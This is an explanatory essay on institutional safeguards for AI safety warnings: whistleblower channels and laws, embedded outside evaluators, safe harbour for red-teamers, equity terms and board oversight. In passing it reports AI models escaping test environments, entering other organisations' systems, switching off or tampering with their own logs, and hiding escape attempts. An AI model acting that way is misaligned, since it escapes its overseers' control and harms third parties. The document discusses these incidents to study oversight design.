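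Staff may reasonably object that the channel belongs to the employer. The initiative's 16 anonymous cases include a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to look for the sources of press leaks. The tool wasn't aimed at people who used the hotline, but staff might still hesitate to trust an anonymous form. One answer is for someone other than the employer to run the channel, as American aviation has done for 50 years.

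### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA reports that include their names. NASA's analysts may call for more details, then remove anything that identifies the sender and circulate the lesson. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally does not impose a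 penalty unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports and says it has never revealed who sent one. That is strong evidence that people will report mistakes to a neutral body that keeps their names secret. The effect on safety is much harder to measure, because training, engines and cockpit warning systems also improved over the decades in which crashes became far rarer.

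No such system is known to exist for AI companies. It might suit near misses best, since several companies can make the same mistake. OpenAI's agents got out of a test, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Claude models also reached the internet from test environments that Anthropic had thought were sealed, then entered other organisations' systems. A company that heard early about a rival's escape could check its own test environments, much as TWA could have warned its pilots.

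Removing names would protect AI researchers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, but only five people might know about a particular test of an unreleased model. Pilots also usually report their own mistakes, so their airlines have little reason to resent the reports, whereas a researcher may be reporting a decision the employer made. The neutral body could wait several months and combine similar cases before publishing, though the delay would make the warning less useful.

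### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws everywhere follow a similar sequence. The researcher reports to a person or authority named in the law, the employer punishes him, and he then asks a court or agency to reverse the punishment or compensate him. The law should lower both his chance of being dismissed and his losses if he is. For AI, the important question is whether newer laws protect researchers who report a danger when no rule has been broken.

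| Law | Whom it protects | Whether it covers a danger that breaks no law | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents | Yes, if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, through the EU's whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Mostly no | Protection in force since August 2026 |
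| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the employer fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Introduced in May 2025, not known to have passed |

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must come about in certain ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The missing log alone probably wouldn't qualify, but it might if the researcher also had evidence that the model was hiding attempts to escape. He could report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over him. SB 53 wouldn't protect him if he told the outside evaluator, and it might not cover him at all if his job was only to train models.

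The largest developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them every month on what the company has done about their report. OpenAI's answer that it had no deadlines may therefore be out of date.

The European rules protect people who report breaches of EU law, so a researcher who thinks a lawful release is reckless generally has no claim to protection. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. A researcher could therefore report a developer for skipping this work.

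Companies can also affect how much SB 53 covers, because the law penalises a developer for breaking the safety framework it publishes. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that OpenAI published a second, weaker framework in May 2026 to comply with the law. The older framework covers models used only internally, while the newer one largely covers models the company releases. A researcher who reports that OpenAI broke a promise made only in the older framework may have to prove a catastrophic danger, not just a broken rule.

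No AI whistleblower is known to have won a case under any of these laws. Under the proposed federal AI law, whistleblowers would start by filing a complaint with the Department of Labor, similar to those filed under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report corporate fraud. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints. Only 3.6% of complainants won at the first stage, and 6.5% of those who appealed won. These rates leave out settlements, so the law may have helped more people than they suggest. Many complainants lost because officials read the law's requirements narrowly.

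Winning may not restore a career either. Lukasz Krupski, whose case is one of six described by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, reported safety concerns at Tesla and won two legal cases. He received only about £10,000 and was still out of work when the initiative published his story. The federal bill would offer more, including reinstatement and double back pay. A researcher who lost a $500,000 salary for a year would receive $1 million. That would fall far short of replacing $3 million in unvested shares, unless he also got his job back or a court counted the shares as damages.

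Employers object that whistleblower protection lets staff reveal trade secrets because of a forecast that informed colleagues dispute. SB 53 limits this risk by protecting reports to officials and managers but not to the press, and by requiring reasonable cause. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have little basis for objecting to that standard, since all four told the Future of Life Institute that their own policies protect people who report in good faith without being certain.

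California also sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The attorney general blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. A lawsuit like this makes it riskier for a company to ignore warnings, whether or not anyone inside it speaks up.

### Embedded evaluators

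Outsiders have mostly tested AI models when they were nearly ready for release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while a company uses it internally, and the danger may depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. (Hobbhahn, the former doctoral student in Tübingen, now runs Apollo.)

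An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually on its equipment. She reads training records and internal tests, questions the people who ran them, runs her own experiments and publishes a report after the company removes confidential details. Because she doesn't have to guess what insiders know, they have less reason to dismiss her warning as uninformed. Researchers with concerns can also talk to her, knowing that she has no stake in the next launch.

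On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, with "employee-like access". A month later, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so Anthropic may have made concessions during the negotiations.

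In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Their terms vary a good deal.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
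| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
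| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access, starting in early December, aren't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

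The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. Transluce couldn't tell the public if it found that an unreleased model had switched off its own log. But it would send the unredacted finding to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. Transluce can also report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

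Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks people should welcome the programme and also say that it breaks the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he notes that OpenAI presented it as a way to meet the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies had signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

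### What METR found at Anthropic

The clearest result of deep access so far comes from METR's work on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed staff, and read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* gives the main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

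METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report understated how much the work was accelerating, which an outsider with only the public version would have struggled to discover.

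Readers can't check most of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risks.

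That argument is reasonable, but it would also be convenient for a company about to sell shares. METR's right to disclose the redactions helps, because readers at least know how much evidence is missing.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so at least one senior person accepted much of the warning. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy, along with new safety measures. No change in Anthropic's conduct is yet known to have resulted from METR's findings. McCandlish also said that this project began well before the September promise and was separate from it. The project therefore shows what deep access can reveal, but it doesn't show how well the new programme works.

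### Rules for talking to evaluators

An on-site evaluator is much less useful if researchers are afraid to speak to her. This is a pressing concern at OpenAI after its October 2026 dismissals. Published rules for contact with outsiders should specify what staff may share, with whom and through which channels.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI is stricter with Apollo. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. A researcher who wanted to raise a concern quietly would therefore have to reveal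 themselves to their employer first.

Approval lists could also keep evaluators from the people who know most. In an invented example, 600 researchers work on a model, OpenAI approves 30 of them, and only two know about a fault. If OpenAI chose the 30 at random, there would be about a 10% chance that the list included at least one of the two. The real chance should be higher, since a company would normally approve people who work on the subject, but it could be lower if managers avoided awkward colleagues.

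Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems that never reach a formal document. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI can also formally confirm what an assessor learns in conversation. Apollo can publish information from such conversations only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

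OpenAI has good reasons to control some of what its employees disclose. An employee may be mistaken or could casually reveal a valuable secret, and confirmation protects against both. OpenAI could require confirmation only before publication and let any employee talk to an evaluator in private, which is close to what METR asked developers for in October. Nobody has yet compared how freely staff speak under the two sets of rules.

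### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company decides much of what the investigators can see. The company also decides whom to invite back, so evaluators have the same incentive to go easy on it as in the Hugging Face investigation.

Financial ties can make this worse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consulting firm, for evaluation work, and the two also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against significant commercial ties of this kind in an open letter. METR and Transluce take no payment for their assessments, although the companies they assess supply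 computing power.

A large experiment in India suggests that these arrangements can determine whether an audit is honest. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Auditors were randomly assigned to these factories, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

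Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, so its results can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of pay and checking.

A similar fund for AI would collect money from every large developer and send evaluators from an approved list. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because far fewer people can judge whether a model is deceptive than can sample a chimney, and those who can may disagree for good reasons. The fund could still stop companies from choosing their evaluators, since that doesn't require agreement about the right answer. The White House Accord commits companies to independent evaluators, but it is voluntary and they still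 choose their own.

### Flaw reports and safe harbour

Most outsiders who find a fault will never work at OpenAI, so they need somewhere to send a warning and some assurance that the company won't punish them for testing its model.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for disclosing flaws. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue these testers, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to close their accounts. The missing-log evaluator might need the technical safe harbour more, since 500 tasks designed to elicit misbehaviour could trigger an automatic abuse filter.

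A year later, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed that an evaluator who finds a fault send the developer a standard form listing the model's version, the steps that produce the fault and the harm it could do. A coordination centre would pass the form to other companies whose models might share the fault. The developer would have time to fix the problem before the evaluator published. This should prevent her warning from ending up with one sympathetic researcher who has no authority to act on it.

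Software security offers encouraging evidence. In 2016, the US Department of Defense invited outsiders to attack some of its public websites in a programme called Hack the Pentagon. About 1,400 people registered, and in less than a month they found 138 genuine flaws. The programme cost about $150,000. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research.

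OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders who report some kinds of flaws, and SB 53 requires California to let the public report serious AI incidents. No coordination centre of the kind Longpre and colleagues proposed is known to be operating. A company can also still decide that a test falls outside its rules.

A safe harbour would protect only people who followed the disclosure rules. Companies may fear that criminals would call themselves researchers, but someone who sold a flaw or used it against the public wouldn't be protected. A bigger difficulty is that developers can't always fix what people report. An engineer can usually close a hole in a website and confirm that it is gone, but training a model to stop tampering with one log might not remove its tendency to hide things. Flaw reports are therefore more promising for specific faults than for general arguments about loss of control.

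### Contracts and equity

The simplest remedy for restrictive exit agreements is a contract in which the company promises never to take back vested shares and lets former employees criticise its safety practices, while still protecting real secrets.

Most leading companies now claim to do much of this. OpenAI dropped its exit terms in 2024 and told the Future of Life Institute that it uses non-disparagement clauses only where both sides agree not to criticise each other. Anthropic said its agreements contain no restrictions that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns.

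Some evidence that limits on non-disclosure agreements matter comes from outside AI. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, studies three US states that stopped employers from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct. Workers' online reviews of their employers then became more negative in industries where the agreements were common. The laws seem to have led workers to share information they had been holding back, although writing an anonymous review carries less risk than accusing an AI company of endangering the public.

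These rules don't cover unvested equity, which is often the larger loss. More frequent vesting would help a little. If a researcher's $4 million grant vests once a year over four years, resigning the day before an anniversary costs him $1 million that he has almost earned. If it vests monthly, the most he can lose this way is about $83,000. Either way, he gives up whatever he would have earned by staying. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its six-month wait before new employees' equity begins to vest, apparently to compete for staff.

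A company could go further and let people who resign over safety keep a year of unvested shares. It would then have to decide whose reasons were sincere, and someone leaving for a rival could claim to be leaving over safety. Giving the same terms to everyone who leaves would avoid that judgement but cost more. No AI company is known to offer this, and nobody has tested whether it would make researchers more willing to act. The research on stock options and whistleblowing is only indirect evidence that it would.

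### Safety teams with protected budgets

A protected budget reserves a fixed amount of money or computing power for safety research, so safety researchers don't have to compete with product teams for it. To be effective, it needs a clear definition, regularly published figures, and someone other than the product managers to approve any cut. Its main purpose is to let a company act on a warning once its researchers have accepted it.

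OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team with none of those protections, as far as outsiders could tell, and the team reportedly never received its share. This is some evidence that a promise alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show how well a board-controlled budget would work.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. For Anthropic, that minimum is less than half a percent of the $45 billion to $64 billion a year it has agreed to pay for cloud computing, though it may spend much more on safety in other ways.

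Managers could object that a fixed share wastes processors when the safety team has no use for them. The team could lend them back for a few days at a time, as long as it alone decided when. A fixed share also does not ensure that the safety work is good, and a company could meet it by relabelling product work as safety research.

### Boards and trusts

When a researcher recommends delaying a release, a board has the power to order the delay. Nonprofit boards and trusts are supposed to give that power to people who don't profit from the release.

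When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions. Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make safety and security decisions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews the company's safety practices and can require changes, including halting a release.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed models on other occasions. He said nobody had resisted. This is some of the best evidence that a board can slow a commercial laboratory, but Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models were delayed, for how long, or why.

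Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can keep up. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff. It isn't known whether anyone told them about the earlier escapes that led up to the Hugging Face attack. Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director within a year, but OpenAI hadn't named one by September 2026. Two people it had appointed to both boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

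More staff and more separate directors would address most of these complaints without a new legal structure. The campaign group's members opposed the restructuring. They also rely on public information, so the committee may have more help than they can see.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic and elect most of the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive. The trust isn't known to have the power to stop a particular model. When Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. There is no public case of the trust changing a safety decision. That could mean that the directors it elects work quietly, that managers already do what the trustees want, or that the trust has little effect.

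OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023, but employees and investors got the decision reversed within days. This is the obvious objection to relying on boards at all. However, dismissing a popular chief executive is far more drastic than delaying a model. A committee that regularly uses a small power and explains why may face less resistance.

### Using several designs together

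David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in autumn 2026 and called for AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. He wanted layers of backup so that one human mistake couldn't cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He argued for this approach but didn't test it on AI companies.

Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If a hotline, an evaluator and a board committee would each miss a warning half the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. But a researcher who fears losing his job may avoid both the hotline and the evaluator, and the committee may then hear nothing, so the real figure could be close to 50%. A committee that receives findings directly from evaluators, as Transluce's agreement provides, depends less on researchers'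 willingness to speak up.

In this table, "tested" means that somebody has used a design and reported what happened, whether or not it worked.

| Design | Grade | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal reporting channels | Tested elsewhere | Firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits |
| Confidential reporting to a neutral body | Tested elsewhere | Millions of aviation reports, with an unmeasured effect on accidents |
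| Whistleblower law | Tested elsewhere | Few complainants won under Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Evaluators with deep access | Tested on AI developers | METR found that Anthropic's public report understated acceleration, but no resulting change is known |
| Evaluators the company doesn't choose or pay | Tested elsewhere | More honest audits and less pollution in Gujarat |
| Published rules for staff contact with outsiders | Argued only | None on whether staff speak more freely |
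| Flaw reporting and safe harbour | Tested elsewhere | 138 flaws found in Hack the Pentagon |
| Limits on non-disparagement and secrecy agreements | Tested elsewhere | More negative employer reviews after three states limited them |
| Equity terms that don't punish leaving | Argued only | Indirect evidence from stock options |
| Protected safety budgets | Tested on AI developers | OpenAI reportedly didn't deliver the computing power it promised |
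| Nonprofit committee that can delay a model | Tested on AI developers | Two formal requests for delay at OpenAI, by its chair's account |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Argued only | No public case of a changed safety decision |
| Nuclear-style layers of safeguards | Argued only | Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants |
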